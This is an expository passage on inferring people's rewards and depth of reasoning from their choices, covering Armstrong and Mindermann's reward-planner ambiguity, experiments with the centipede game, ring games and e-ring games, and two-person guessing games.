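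Watching the player in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity when the analyst knows the planner, but it doesn't help when the analyst has to infer the planner too. Suppose the analyst also watches the person after the roads change. If each combination of town and road network is treated as a separate state, the observations form one longer policy, and the same five kinds of explanation fit it.

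The analyst might require the reward to stay the same when the roads change. This rules out a reward for "whatever the person does" if the person acts differently in the same town. But a habit can vary with the roads, and the explanation in the bottom row always remains possible, because minimising the opposite of a reward function leads to the same action as maximising the original function in every environment.

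### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove half of their case against this remedy and argue only informally for the rest.

The proven half of the claim is that the strange explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does is 1,000,000 bits long, and that small operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or turning a policy into a fixed habit, take at most 100 bits each. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be used to generate it, so together they need at least 999,900 bits. The habit explanation needs at most 1,000,100 bits, because it is the program for the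 behaviour plus one small operation, so it is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest explanation. The proof requires a programming language in which the small operations are short, which is a mild condition.

The other half is a conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than this. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons:

- A full account of someone's planner has to include a great deal of detail about their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.
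- People disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and in another some people changed their minds about which choice was rational. Picking one reasonable account therefore seems to need information that isn't in the behaviour.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate goals from errors for a very long time without finding one.

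The conclusion depends on this conjecture because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Suppose the habit takes 1,000,050 bits. The habit is overwhelmingly more probable if the reasonable explanation takes 1,010,000 bits, but overwhelmingly less probable if the reasonable explanation takes 999,950. Both cases are consistent with what Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

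In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, a reviewer of an earlier draft called a version of this premise a strong assumption that the paper had not justified. The reviewer later found the explanation in the authors' response convincing.

A later objection to the same premise compares people with physics. Physicists explain events by laws together with starting conditions. One could instead suppose that the universe started empty and that the only law lists everything that happens. This explanation is also only slightly longer than the shortest one, and the true laws are also complicated and not yet fully known. Yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

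The objection is right that complexity alone proves nothing. Human behaviour is complicated, and a complicated planner and reward may be the shortest way to generate it. Past failure to find them is also weak evidence. The point about missing information is harder to dismiss, because information that nobody could recover from the behaviour would add length. But "take the shortest program that generates this behaviour" is a short instruction. If that program contains the person's goals and biases, extracting them may add little length. Whether it does contain them is an open question about how minds work, and the conjecture remains unproved.

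The objection is much weaker against the explanation that reverses both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this reversal changes the explanation's length only slightly, and which version is shorter may depend on the programming language. More data can't widen the gap, because both versions predict the same data. Physicists can ignore two negations that cancel in their laws, since every prediction stays the same, but someone who wants to use the reward function on its own can't ignore the reversal.

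Preferring explanations that run quickly doesn't solve the problem either, because the habit takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply them. People presumably share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

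### A planner that is slightly wrong

Assuming that people are broadly competent rules out the reversed explanation, but the analyst must still choose a specific planner, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate planner leads to a mostly accurate reward function. They find that this depends on the kind of error, and for each standard planner they derive conditions that determine which departures from it are tolerable.

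A common error is to assume the wrong kind of discounting. Most of these models discount by the same factor at every step, but many people seem to discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose someone divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2*t* when it is *t* days away. They prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only about $91.70 to them now. But they also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $15.30 and $14.30 to them now. Someone who discounted by the same factor every day would make the same choice both times. An analyst who assumes that kind of discounting must conclude that the person made a mistake, or that money is worth more to them on some dates than on others.

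Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that assuming the wrong one can cause large errors in the inferred reward. More accurate models reduced the errors. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that a mistake about which options the person had available can be catastrophic in some cases.

In games, depth of reasoning is part of the planner, and getting it wrong by one step can ruin the estimate of the player's goals. In Safe or Risky, suppose the risky prize is worth *v* = 3 and the precision is 1. If the player thinks L has probability 0.45 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the analyst will estimate *v* at 2.7, which is only slightly off. The error is much larger if the player is at level 2 and the analyst assumes level 1. The level-2 player expects R and picks Safe 73 percent of the time.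 A level-1 player would do that only if the prize were worth nothing, so the analyst estimates *v* at 0, and would do so even if the prize were worth 100.

In a game against an opponent, the same move can even be equally sensible under opposite goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Only one hand that Bob might have would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the favourable odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the winning hand. These goals are opposites in this hand, but neither requires assuming that Alice plans in a strange way. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would help to tell the goals apart, provided that she wanted the same thing in both hands.

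### Inferring payoffs without assuming equilibrium

Economists face this problem when they infer profits from firms' decisions. They usually assume the firms are in equilibrium. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, asked how much economists could still learn if they assumed only a certain order of rationality. They found that the lower the order, the wider the range of payoffs that fit the data.

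In one of their games, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 0 if it stays out, *t* if it enters alone, and *t* − *a* if its rival also enters, where *a* is the cost of competition. Each firm knows its own *t* but not its rival's. The researcher sees only which firms enter.

For example, suppose *t* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, both firms know this, and *a* is between 0 and 1. Firms enter 40 percent of the time, and the researcher wants to know *a*.

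If the firms are only rational (order 1), they may expect anything of their rivals. The most pessimistic firm is certain that its rival will enter, so it enters only if *t* exceeds *a*. The probability of this is (1 − *a*)/2, which can't be more than the observed 40 percent, so *a* must be at least 0.2. Nothing rules out higher values, because a firm facing a large cost may be optimistic that its rival will stay out.

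At order 2, a firm also knows that its rival is rational. A rational firm never enters when *t* is negative, so the rival enters at most half the time and competition lowers the firm's expected profit by at most *a*/2. Even the most pessimistic firm now enters with probability (1 − *a*/2)/2, so *a* must be at least 0.4.

At order 3, a firm knows its rival will enter at least that often, which also gives an upper limit. If *a* were 1, the rival would enter at least a quarter of the time. Competition would then cost at least 0.25 on average, and the firm would enter at most 37.5 percent of the time, which is too low.

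| What the researcher assumes about the firms | Values of *a* that fit 40 percent entry |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Order 2 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Order 3 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Order 4 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5 |

The researcher who assumes equilibrium gets an exact answer only because of that assumption. If the firms were only at order 1 and the true cost was 0.9, this researcher would still report 0.5. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer found a similar contrast when they simulated a version in which each firm knows the other's profits. Assuming equilibrium narrowed the costs to a small region around their true values, while assuming order 1 gave only a minimum for them.

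Conversely, if the researcher knew that *a* was 0.7, an entry rate of 40 percent would be compatible with orders 1 and 2 but too high for order 3, so the firms could not all be at order 3 or above. If *a* is unknown, every order in the table has some value of *a* that fits, and the researcher can't tell from the entry rate how deeply the firms reason. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show more generally that if the data determine the payoffs, they also determine the highest order that all the players satisfy. Otherwise the data may rule out some high orders, but failing to rule one out doesn't show that the players have reached it.

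Better data can partly replace assumptions about reasoning. Suppose the researcher and both firms can see something that affects only the rival's profits, such as its distance from a supplier, and that sometimes makes the rival almost certain to enter or almost certain to stay out. A firm at order 2 understands this, so the researcher knows what the firm expects and can recover its payoffs exactly. A firm at order 1 need not expect its rival to respond sensibly even in these cases, so the researcher can still find only a minimum for the cost of competition.

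### Three reasons to pass in the centipede game

Experimenters at least choose the money at stake, but they still don't know what else players value. The centipede game shows how much this matters. The longer version below is from *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009), which calls the players White and Black. Each pass continues the game and increases the total prize. Amounts are in dollars.

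| Where the game ends | White gets | Black gets |
|---|---|---|
| White stops at once | 4 | 1 |
| Black stops at the first turn | 2 | 8 |
| White stops at the second turn | 16 | 4 |
| Black stops at the second turn | 8 | 32 |
| White stops at the third turn | 64 | 16 |
| Black stops at the third turn | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | 256 | 64 |

As in the shorter version, working backwards implies that White should stop at once. Suppose White passes instead.

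White may be altruistic. If White gives the other player's money a weight of *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*, stopping at once is worth 4 − 3*w* to White. Passing is worth 2 + 6*w*, even if Black stops immediately afterwards, so passing is at least as good when *w* is 2/9 or more. The payoffs keep the same proportions at every turn, so the same threshold applies throughout the game to both players. A player whose *w* is at least 2/9 can reason perfectly and still never stop.

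Alternatively, White may be entirely selfish but expect Black to pass. White then plans to stop at the second turn and collect 16. If Black passes with probability *q*, this plan is worth 2 + 14*q* on average, which is more than 4 as long as *q* exceeds 1/7.

Or White may be reasoning in a limited number of steps. Let level 0 stop or pass with equal probability at every turn. A selfish White then behaves like this:

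| White's level | When White stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 or 3 | Third turn |
| 4 or 5 | Second turn |
| 6 or more | First turn |

A level-5 player still passes once, so passing at the first turn is a poor sign of shallow reasoning, even if the experimenter knows that the player is selfish.

### What experiments with the centipede game found

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that people rarely stopped at once in games of this type. According to *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* by Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), the games had four or six turns, and only 37 of 662 ended at the first one. Most ended in the middle or later, and their play changed little with practice.

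McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by supposing that 5 percent of players were altruists who always passed, and that everyone knew such people existed. They also allowed for errors in play and in beliefs. With the payoffs above, 5 percent is well short of one in seven, so altruists alone would not make it worthwhile for a selfish White to pass. But selfish players can profit by pretending to be altruists, as Engineering & Science (1994), Caltech's magazine, explained. If Black passes, White may think Black is an altruist and pass once more, planning to stop at the next turn. Black then stops first and takes a larger prize. A few altruists can therefore cause a lot of passing by selfish players.

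Mark Fey joined McKelvey and Palfrey to test the role of altruism in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. The total prize never grows in these games, so a wish to increase it can't explain why players pass. Stopping at once is both the equilibrium and the fair outcome. Iriberri and colleagues report that fewer than half of the pairs initially stopped at once, though people moved closer to equilibrium with experience. But many more people stopped at once than in the original experiment, which suggests that the growing prize had been one reason for passing.

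In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) asked players what they expected as well as what they would do. She ran a growing version and a constant-sum version, each with 60 students. In both versions, a selfish first mover should pass if they thought the opponent had more than a 1/3 chance of passing. Compared with players in the constant-sum version, those in the growing version chose the most profitable action given their stated beliefs less often, and were less likely to believe that their opponents would maximise their own earnings. The growing prize thus seems to have affected both what players wanted and what they expected others to want.

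#### Chess players and the race to 100

Expert chess players are used to working backwards, so when they pass, lack of ability is a less likely reason. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players stopped at once, and so did every player with the title of Grandmaster, the highest in chess. In a laboratory experiment, students playing against chess players came closer to equilibrium. Levitt and colleagues add that the chess players stopped at once less often when they faced students. The players' reasoning ability is unlikely to have changed with the opponent, so their expectations of each other probably mattered. They may also have felt differently about being generous to a student than to an expert.

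Levitt and colleagues recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments in 2008 and found almost the opposite. Only 3.9 percent of the first movers stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did.

The same players also took part in a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10 while the other gets nothing. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. For instance, if the opponent starts by adding 3, the second player adds 7. There is no larger prize to share, and the strategy works whatever the opponent does, so neither generosity nor expectations about the opponent should affect how people play.

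Nearly 60 percent of the chess players solved this race, but none of those who played it perfectly stopped at the first turn of the centipede game. The best performers in the race passed at nearly 84 percent of the turns they reached, almost exactly as often as players who showed no skill at the race.

This is good evidence that most of these people passed for some reason other than being unable to work backwards. It is weaker evidence about their depth of reasoning. As Levitt and colleagues acknowledge, a player can win the race without predicting the opponent's moves, while stopping at once in the centipede game depends on predicting what the opponent will do. So a high score in the race shows that a player can plan many moves ahead, but not that they can follow many steps of "they think that I think". The race also doesn't show whether those who passed were generous or expected their opponents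 to pass.

| Study | Players | How often the game ended at the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | Laboratory subjects | 6% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Chess players | 69% (Grandmasters 100%) |
| Levitt and colleagues | Chess players | 3.9% (Grandmasters 0%) |

Differences in ability can't easily explain the gap between the two studies of chess players, since both included Grandmasters playing the same general type of game. Different expectations could explain it. White should pass only if at least one opponent in seven will pass, so a group in which everyone expects some passing could behave very differently from one in which everyone expects stopping. But the choices would look the same if one group had been more cooperative.

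#### Sixteen different centipede games

Iriberri and colleagues argue that the growing-sum and constant-sum versions of the centipede game are badly suited to separating the possible explanations. They designed 16 versions in which the total payoff grew, shrank, stayed the same or varied, and the rewards for stopping and passing differed. They chose the payoffs to make the explanations' predictions differ as much as possible.

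Their subjects wrote down a complete plan for every game and saw no results until all the games were over. In ordinary play, someone who plans to stop late may never reveal that plan, because the opponent stops first. Asking for plans avoids this problem, and withholding results prevents people from learning about their opponents between games.

The researchers then estimated all the explanations together to find what share of people each one accounted for. Only about 10 percent of people stopped at once in most of the games. Level-*k* reasoning and quantal response equilibrium together accounted for most of the other choices, each fitting different people. Altruism and similar motives explained very little. The estimated mixture of explanations also predicted choices in games left out of the estimation.

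This is stronger evidence against altruism than any single version of the game could provide. But the method identifies people whose choices fit one explanation across many games. Someone who reasons in levels but is also slightly generous might be classified as a level-*k* player who makes a few mistakes. That may be why Wang found signs that the growing prize affected people's motives, while Iriberri and colleagues found hardly anyone whose main motive was altruism.

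### Estimating the reward and the planner together

Researchers can estimate goals and reasoning limits together if they restrict the possibilities they consider for both. Suppose someone takes an immediate reward of 1 instead of a prize of 10 that is three steps away. They may have little interest in the prize and value it at a twentieth of its face value, or 0.5. They may be impatient, with a discount factor of 0.4 per step, which makes the prize worth 0.64 to them when they choose. Or they may look only two steps ahead and not see the prize, so they give it a value of 0. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the prize's distance and size.

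| Explanation | 10, three steps away | 10, one step away | 100, three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest in the prize | Refuses (0.5) | Refuses (0.5) | Waits (5) |
| Impatience | Refuses (0.64) | Waits (4) | Waits (6.4) |
| Looks two steps ahead | Refuses (0) | Waits (10) | Refuses (0) |

This works because the list is short. The analyst has ruled out a fixed habit in advance, although Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that one would fit any row. The analyst has also assumed that the person always looks the same distance ahead, but Alaoui and Penta found that people behaved as if they took more steps when more money was at stake. If a prize of 100 makes a short-sighted person look one step further, that person will wait for it, and the analyst will mistake them for an impatient person.

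Real applications use larger versions of the same idea. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) that inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This lets researchers use the data to tell these biases apart, but a bias the model leaves out will distort the estimated preferences. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) applied a similar approach to simple economic games, with players who infer how impulsive their opponents are and how far ahead those opponents plan.

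A less restrictive method is to let the planner take almost any form but start it close to noisy rationality and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. The starting point steers the method away from the reversed explanation. Since the data fit both explanations equally well, the result still depends on people really being closer to competent than to perverse.

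Analysts can also learn the planner separately, by first watching people in tasks where the reward is known. They then learn the reward in other tasks by assuming that the same planner applies. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this two-step approach and concluded that it brings significant practical challenges.

The race to 100 gives one reason to doubt that a planner learned from one game will predict play in another. Levitt and colleagues also ran a version in which players could add any number from 1 to 10. The winning totals then become 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89 and 100, and the first player can force a win. The prize is the same and the reasoning almost the same, but the change considerably affected how well the chess players did. An analyst who had learned their planner from one version would have predicted their play in the other poorly, even knowing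 exactly what the players wanted.

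## Games built to separate depths of reasoning

In Safe or Risky, R was dominant for the opponent, and players with quite different depths, beliefs and tastes could all pick Safe. Suppose the experimenter changes only the opponent's payoffs, so that L is dominant instead. Safe still pays 1, and Risky still pays *v* if the opponent plays L and 0 otherwise.

A depth-2 player looks for the opponent's dominant action, so they expect R in the first game and L in the second. If *v* is above 1, they switch from Safe to Risky. Only the opponent's payoffs differ between the two games, and a depth-1 player ignores those payoffs. They therefore give L the same chance *q* in both games and, whatever *q* is, make the same choice both times.

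| Choice when R is dominant, then when L is dominant | Who would make it, leaving errors aside |
|---|---|
| Safe, then Risky | Depth 2 or more, with *v* above 1 |
| Safe, then Safe | Depth 1 with *q* × *v* below 1, or any depth with *v* below 1 |
| Risky, then Risky | Depth 1 with *q* × *v* above 1 |
| Risky, then Safe | Nobody |

This is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some feature of the game cannot affect players of a given depth, so a player who reacts to that feature must have some other depth. Here a switch from Safe to Risky rules out depth 1, even if the experimenter knows neither *v* nor the player's anchor.

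The second game also separates two noisy players who cannot be told apart in the first. In the first game with *v* = 3, a level-2 player with a precision of 1 picks Safe 73 percent of the time, as does a level-1 player with a precision of 4 who assigns L a probability of 1/4. In the second game, where L is dominant, the level-1 player still picks Safe 73 percent of the time, but the level-2 player picks it only 12 percent of the time.

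The experimenter no longer has to know what a player thinks naive people do, only that this belief doesn't depend on the naive person's payoffs. But a depth-1 player may think naive people choose the action with the largest payoff listed, so changing those payoffs changes what the player expects. A player who cares about the opponent's earnings may also switch actions because those earnings have changed, without predicting what the opponent will do.

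A switch also shows only that a player's depth is at least 2. To find out how much deeper someone reasons, the experimenter needs a longer chain of players.

### Kneeland's ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used a four-player ring game of the kind Jin later adapted. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with Player 1 following Player 4. But Player 4 has a dominant action, so the reasoning can start there.

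Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, give an example with three actions for each player. Player 3's payoffs are:

| | Player 4 plays *j* | Player 4 plays *k* | Player 4 plays *l* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 200 | 140 | 80 |
| *h* | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| *i* | 0 | 160 | 160 |

Player 3's best reply is therefore *g* to *j*, *i* to *k* and *h* to *l*. The whole ring works like this:

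| Player | Best replies to the next player |
|---|---|
| 4 | *j*, whatever Player 1 does |
| 3 | *g* to *j*, *h* to *l*, *i* to *k* |
| 2 | *e* to *g*, *d* to *h*, *f* to *i* |
| 1 | *a* to *e*, *c* to *d*, *b* to *f* |

Player 4 plays *j*, so Player 3 should play *g*, Player 2 should play *e* and Player 1 should play *a*. Kneeland added a second ring in which only Player 4's payoffs are different. If *l* is dominant for Player 4 in that ring, Player 3 should play *h*, Player 2 should play *d* and Player 1 should play *c*. Players 1, 2 and 3 should therefore change their actions between the rings, even though their own payoffs stay the same.

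Each subject plays all four positions in both rings, making eight choices. Kneeland's exclusion restriction is that a player whose order of rationality is exactly *k* does not react to the payoffs of anyone *k* or more places further along the ring. For example, Player 4 is one place away from Player 3 and two places away from Player 2. A subject of order 2 therefore reacts to the change as Player 3 but not as Player 2. In the example, the choices in the first and second ring would be:

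| Order of rationality | As Player 4 | As Player 3 | As Player 2 | As Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *j*, *l* | Same action twice | Same action twice | Same action twice |
| 2 | *j*, *l* | *g*, *h* | Same action twice | Same action twice |
| 3 | *j*, *l* | *g*, *h* | *e*, *d* | Same action twice |
| 4 or more | *j*, *l* | *g*, *h* | *e*, *d* | *a*, *c* |

Without the exclusion restriction, these choices would put only an upper limit on a subject's order. Someone who plays *g* in both rings as Player 3 can't be certain that Player 4 is rational, because *g* is a poor reply to *l*, so their order is at most 1. Someone who plays *g* and then *h* has replied correctly both times, but an order-1 player could do the same by happening to expect *j* in one ring and *l* in the other. The restriction rules out that coincidence, which gives a lower limit.

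The design also needs few assumptions about utility. A player who is certain of the next player's action compares sure amounts, so their attitude to risk doesn't matter. The design only assumes that players prefer more money to less and don't care what the others earn.

Kneeland found that 93 percent of subjects reached at least order 1, 71 percent at least order 2, 44 percent at least order 3 and 22 percent at least order 4. The last two figures are high compared with results from Nagel's guessing games, where few people seemed to go beyond two steps, though orders and steps measure different things.

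Subjects rarely match a pattern by luck. With three actions, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to make the eight choices, and only 40 fit any row of the table. People make mistakes, so Kneeland assigned each subject to the closest row, allowing one choice that didn't fit, and put subjects with more misfits in order 0. In the doctoral dissertation *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, Jin (2016) simulated players who chose at random and found that about 6 percent passed as order 1 or above under this rule. Allowing two misfits raised the figure to about 24 percent.

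### Whether the exclusion restriction holds

Jin noticed that in one of Kneeland's two rings, the right action for Players 1, 2 and 3 was also the row with the largest total payoff. Someone who gave the other players no thought might well choose that row. As Player 1, 82.5 percent of subjects chose correctly in that ring, but only 41.3 percent did in the other. Using two rings gives some protection against mistaking such a person for a deep reasoner, because anyone who always picks the row with the largest total will pick the same row in both rings.

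To see how much such details matter, Jin tested two new pairs of rings on 192 Berkeley undergraduates, half with each pair. In the first pair, the right action never had the largest total, and the distribution of orders was statistically indistinguishable from Kneeland's. In one ring of the second pair, the right actions for Players 1, 2 and 3 had the smallest totals and included a payoff of zero. About 10 percent of subjects given the second pair were at order 3 or above, compared with over 40 percent of those given the first.

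Some of these subjects could clearly follow the chain of reasoning. Jin found 17 people whose choices were close to a simple rule: take the correct action unless its row contains a zero, and otherwise take the row with the largest total. Three of them chose correctly in all four positions of the ring without the unattractive rows. Jin argues that the method ranked such people too low.

How to interpret a player who avoids a possible payoff of zero depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. The zero is a risk only if the next player might not choose rationally, so a person who avoids it probably isn't certain that others are rational, which means their order of rationality is low. But they have still worked out what a rational player would do. This difference is similar to the gap Friedenberg and Kneeland measured between the rationality bound and the strategic bound.

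Jin also checked the exclusion restriction. Under this restriction, a subject whose order was too low to find the right action in a position should have chosen the same action there in both rings. Kneeland's subjects did so more than 80 percent of the time, but Jin's did so only 52 percent of the time with one pair and 56 percent with the other. Choosing at random from three actions would produce a match a third of the time.

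The payoffs may explain part of the difference. Kneeland's rings included unattractive rows that hardly anyone chose, which left two plausible actions and made accidental matches more common. Jin also limited subjects to 60 seconds per game, whereas Kneeland set no time limit and made subjects wait 90 seconds before choosing. Even so, the restriction describes behaviour less well than Kneeland's own data suggest.

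Lim and Xiong made a related criticism in *On Identifying Higher Order Rationality* (2016), after having subjects play Kneeland's ring games several times. According to Cerigioni and colleagues, up to 77 percent of the subjects violated the restriction by changing their action at least once. If people change their choices when the game has not changed, a different choice in the second ring is weaker evidence that they noticed Player 4's new payoffs.

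But "at least once" is a harsh standard, because someone who makes a mistake on one choice in 20 will make at least one mistake in 30 choices about 79 percent of the time. Random changes are unlikely to look like deep reasoning, because a subject has to choose the correct action in each ring. For Player 3, only one of the nine pairs of actions is correct. Inconsistent choices make it harder to classify people, but they can't easily explain why 22 percent of Kneeland's subjects reached the top order.

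A player might also believe that the opponent can reason further than they can. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) note in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* that the leading models do not allow for this belief, and they propose and test a way to detect it. In a ring game, such a player might react to Player 4's new payoffs simply because they expect a cleverer player to react, even if they can't work out how that player would react.

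Kneeland accepted that ring games may make step-by-step reasoning more natural. Players can see whose choice to think about next, so some may reason through every step only because the experimenter has laid the steps out for them.

### The e-ring games

Cerigioni and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of ring games without giving subjects this help. They began with two requirements, which they treated as axioms.

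The first requirement, lower order consistency, is that a game that tests for one order must also test for every order below it. The 2/3 guessing game doesn't meet this requirement. A guess of 17 survives four rounds of crossing out, but the player may have picked it because it's their birthday, and the experimenter can't check whether they would have passed the easier tests. Someone who picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random has about a one-in-five chance of landing below 20, which counts as order 4 or above. Ring games meet the requirement because each position tests a different order.

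Cerigioni and colleagues' second requirement, absence of framing, is that the payoffs shouldn't lead players along a single path of reasoning. In a ring game, Player 1 can only think about Player 2, then Player 3, then Player 4. They draw a link from one role to another if the first role's payoff depends on the second role's action, leaving out any role with a dominant action. A role that tests order *n*, where *n* is 2 or more, must have at least two different paths of *n* − 1 links starting from it. If *n* is 3 or more, there must also be two paths of *n* − 2 links.

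The simplest games that meet both requirements and test up to order 4 are a new kind called e-ring games. These have only two players. Each player receives one or two messages, and their payoffs depend on how many they received. Player 2 always receives the same number as Player 1 or one more. Each player knows their own number but may not know whether the other received one or two.

| Role | Messages the other player may have | Right action | Order needed |
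|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 with two messages | Two | *C* | 1 |
| Player 2 with two messages | One or two, equally likely | *c* | 2 |
| Player 1 with one message | One or two, equally likely | *C* | 3 |
| Player 2 with one message | One | *c* | 4 |

The payoffs below are from a version of the paper that Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2019) published earlier under the same title. Player 1 with two messages has *C* as a dominant action. With two messages, Player 2 gets:

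| | Player 2 plays *a* | Player 2 plays *b* | Player 2 plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays *A* | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| Player 1 plays *B* | 120 | 40 | 140 |
| Player 1 plays *C* | 160 | 80 | 200 |

Player 2 would want to play *a* only if *A* was likely. But *A* is dominated for Player 1 with either number of messages, so a Player 2 who believes that Player 1 is rational plays *c*.

Player 1 with one message gets more from *C* than from *B* unless Player 2 is likely to play *a*. Player 2 will not play *a*, because with two messages they play *c*, by the previous step, and with one message *a* is dominated. Player 1 therefore plays *C*. Finally, Player 2 with one message gets 140 from *c* and 100 from *b* if Player 1 plays *C*, but 80 from *c* and 140 from *b* if Player 1 plays *B*. They can therefore be sure that *c* is right only if they have followed all the earlier steps.

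Players can't read this sequence off the structure as they can in a ring. Player 2 with two messages has to consider both Player 1 with two messages, whose choice is easy to predict, and Player 1 with one message, who is in turn trying to predict Player 2. It isn't obvious which to consider first.

#### How the games classified the same students

Cerigioni and colleagues had 229 engineering students in Madrid make eight decisions in ring games and eight in e-ring games. The students also played a pair of two-player games with four actions each, and guessing games with *p* = 2/3 and *p* = 1/3. For each type of game, the researchers assigned each student the highest order that fitted all of the student's choices, instead of using the exclusion restriction.

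Students often showed a high order in the guessing game with *p* = 2/3 when they didn't in the other games. Of the 52 students who were at order 0 or 1 in both the ring and e-ring games, 84.6 percent were at order 2 or above in the 2/3 game, compared with 63.5 percent in the four-action games and 38.5 percent in the 1/3 game.

The gap between the two guessing games supports the worry that some players simply pick lucky numbers. A guess of 17 counts as order 4 when *p* = 2/3 but only as order 1 when *p* = 1/3, where order 4 requires a guess below about 1.2. Cerigioni and colleagues also report that many students who explained low guesses gave reasons such as a birth date or a favourite number.

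These comparisons treat the ring and e-ring games as the more accurate measure, which is reasonable but not certain. A student's order in those games is the lowest that any of eight choices allows, so one mistake can lower it. A single guess leaves much less room for such a mistake. Some students who appeared shallow in the ring games may have reasoned quite deeply and made a mistake.

Cerigioni and colleagues looked for framing among the 48 students who were at order 0 or 1 in at least two of the other games. If ring games prompt people to reason in steps, the effect should be strongest among students who showed little sign of doing so elsewhere.

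| Order reached | E-ring games | Ring games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 35.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 or more | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 20.8% |

The differences are in the expected direction, though the last row compares only 4 students with 10. Students who played the ring games first also had an average order 9.8 percent higher in the e-ring games. This doesn't look like a general effect of practice, since students who played the e-ring games first did slightly worse in the ring games.

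Another explanation is that e-ring games are harder to understand. In the earlier version, 76 percent of students passed the comprehension test for the e-ring games, compared with 95 percent for the ring games, though the e-ring test was also longer. Playing a ring game first might have helped students by getting them used to this kind of table. The experiment can't fully separate framing from difficulty, so the true orders may lie somewhere between the two sets of results.

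A student's measured order of reasoning depends on the game. The most common order was 4 in the 2/3 guessing game, 2 in the four-action games and 1 in the rest, and none of the 229 students had the same order in every type of game. The correlation between students' orders in the ring games and the e-ring games was only 0.24. Order in the e-ring games correlated most strongly with university entrance scores, but that correlation was also only 0.24.

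### Guesses that identify a type

In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006), Costa-Gomes and Crawford used sequences of exact guesses to separate depths of reasoning. In these games, each player has a permitted range and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to their own target multiplied by the opponent's guess. The ranges and targets differ from game to game.

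Suppose your range is 100 to 900 and your target is 0.7, while your opponent's range is 300 to 900 and their target is 1.3. If level-0 players guess the midpoint of their range on average, then at level 1 you expect your opponent to guess 600, so you guess 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-1 opponent expects you to guess 500 and guesses 1.3 × 500 = 650, so at level 2 you guess 0.7 × 650 = 455.

The table adds two more games. In game 2, your range is still 100 to 900, but your target is 0.5. The opponent's range is 100 to 500, with a target of 1.5. Game 3 is game 1 with the roles swapped.

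| Game | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 455 | 382.2 | 210 |
| 2 | 150 | 250 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 650 | 546 | 591.5 | 300 |

Someone who guesses 455, 250 and 546 is almost certainly at level 2. A player picking whole numbers at random would produce this sequence less than once in 300 million attempts. In Nagel's game, by contrast, about one random whole-number guess in 17 falls in her interval for step 2.

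These games can also separate types of reasoning that lead to the same guess in Nagel's. In Nagel's games, a player who crosses out dominated guesses once and then best-responds to the rest makes the same guess as a level-2 player. In game 1, the opponent has no dominated guesses to cross out, so this player would still expect an average of 600 and guess 420, while a level-2 player guesses 455.

An unknown anchor is less of a problem too. If the anchor is the middle of the range, level-2 reasoning explains all three guesses. To explain them as level-1 guesses, an analyst would have to assume that the player expected naive opponents to guess 650, 500 and 420, numbers that have no simple connection with the opponents' ranges. The analyst must still assume that the player uses the same rule for the anchor in every game, but this is more believable here than it was for hiding and coordinating,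 because these games differ only in their numbers.

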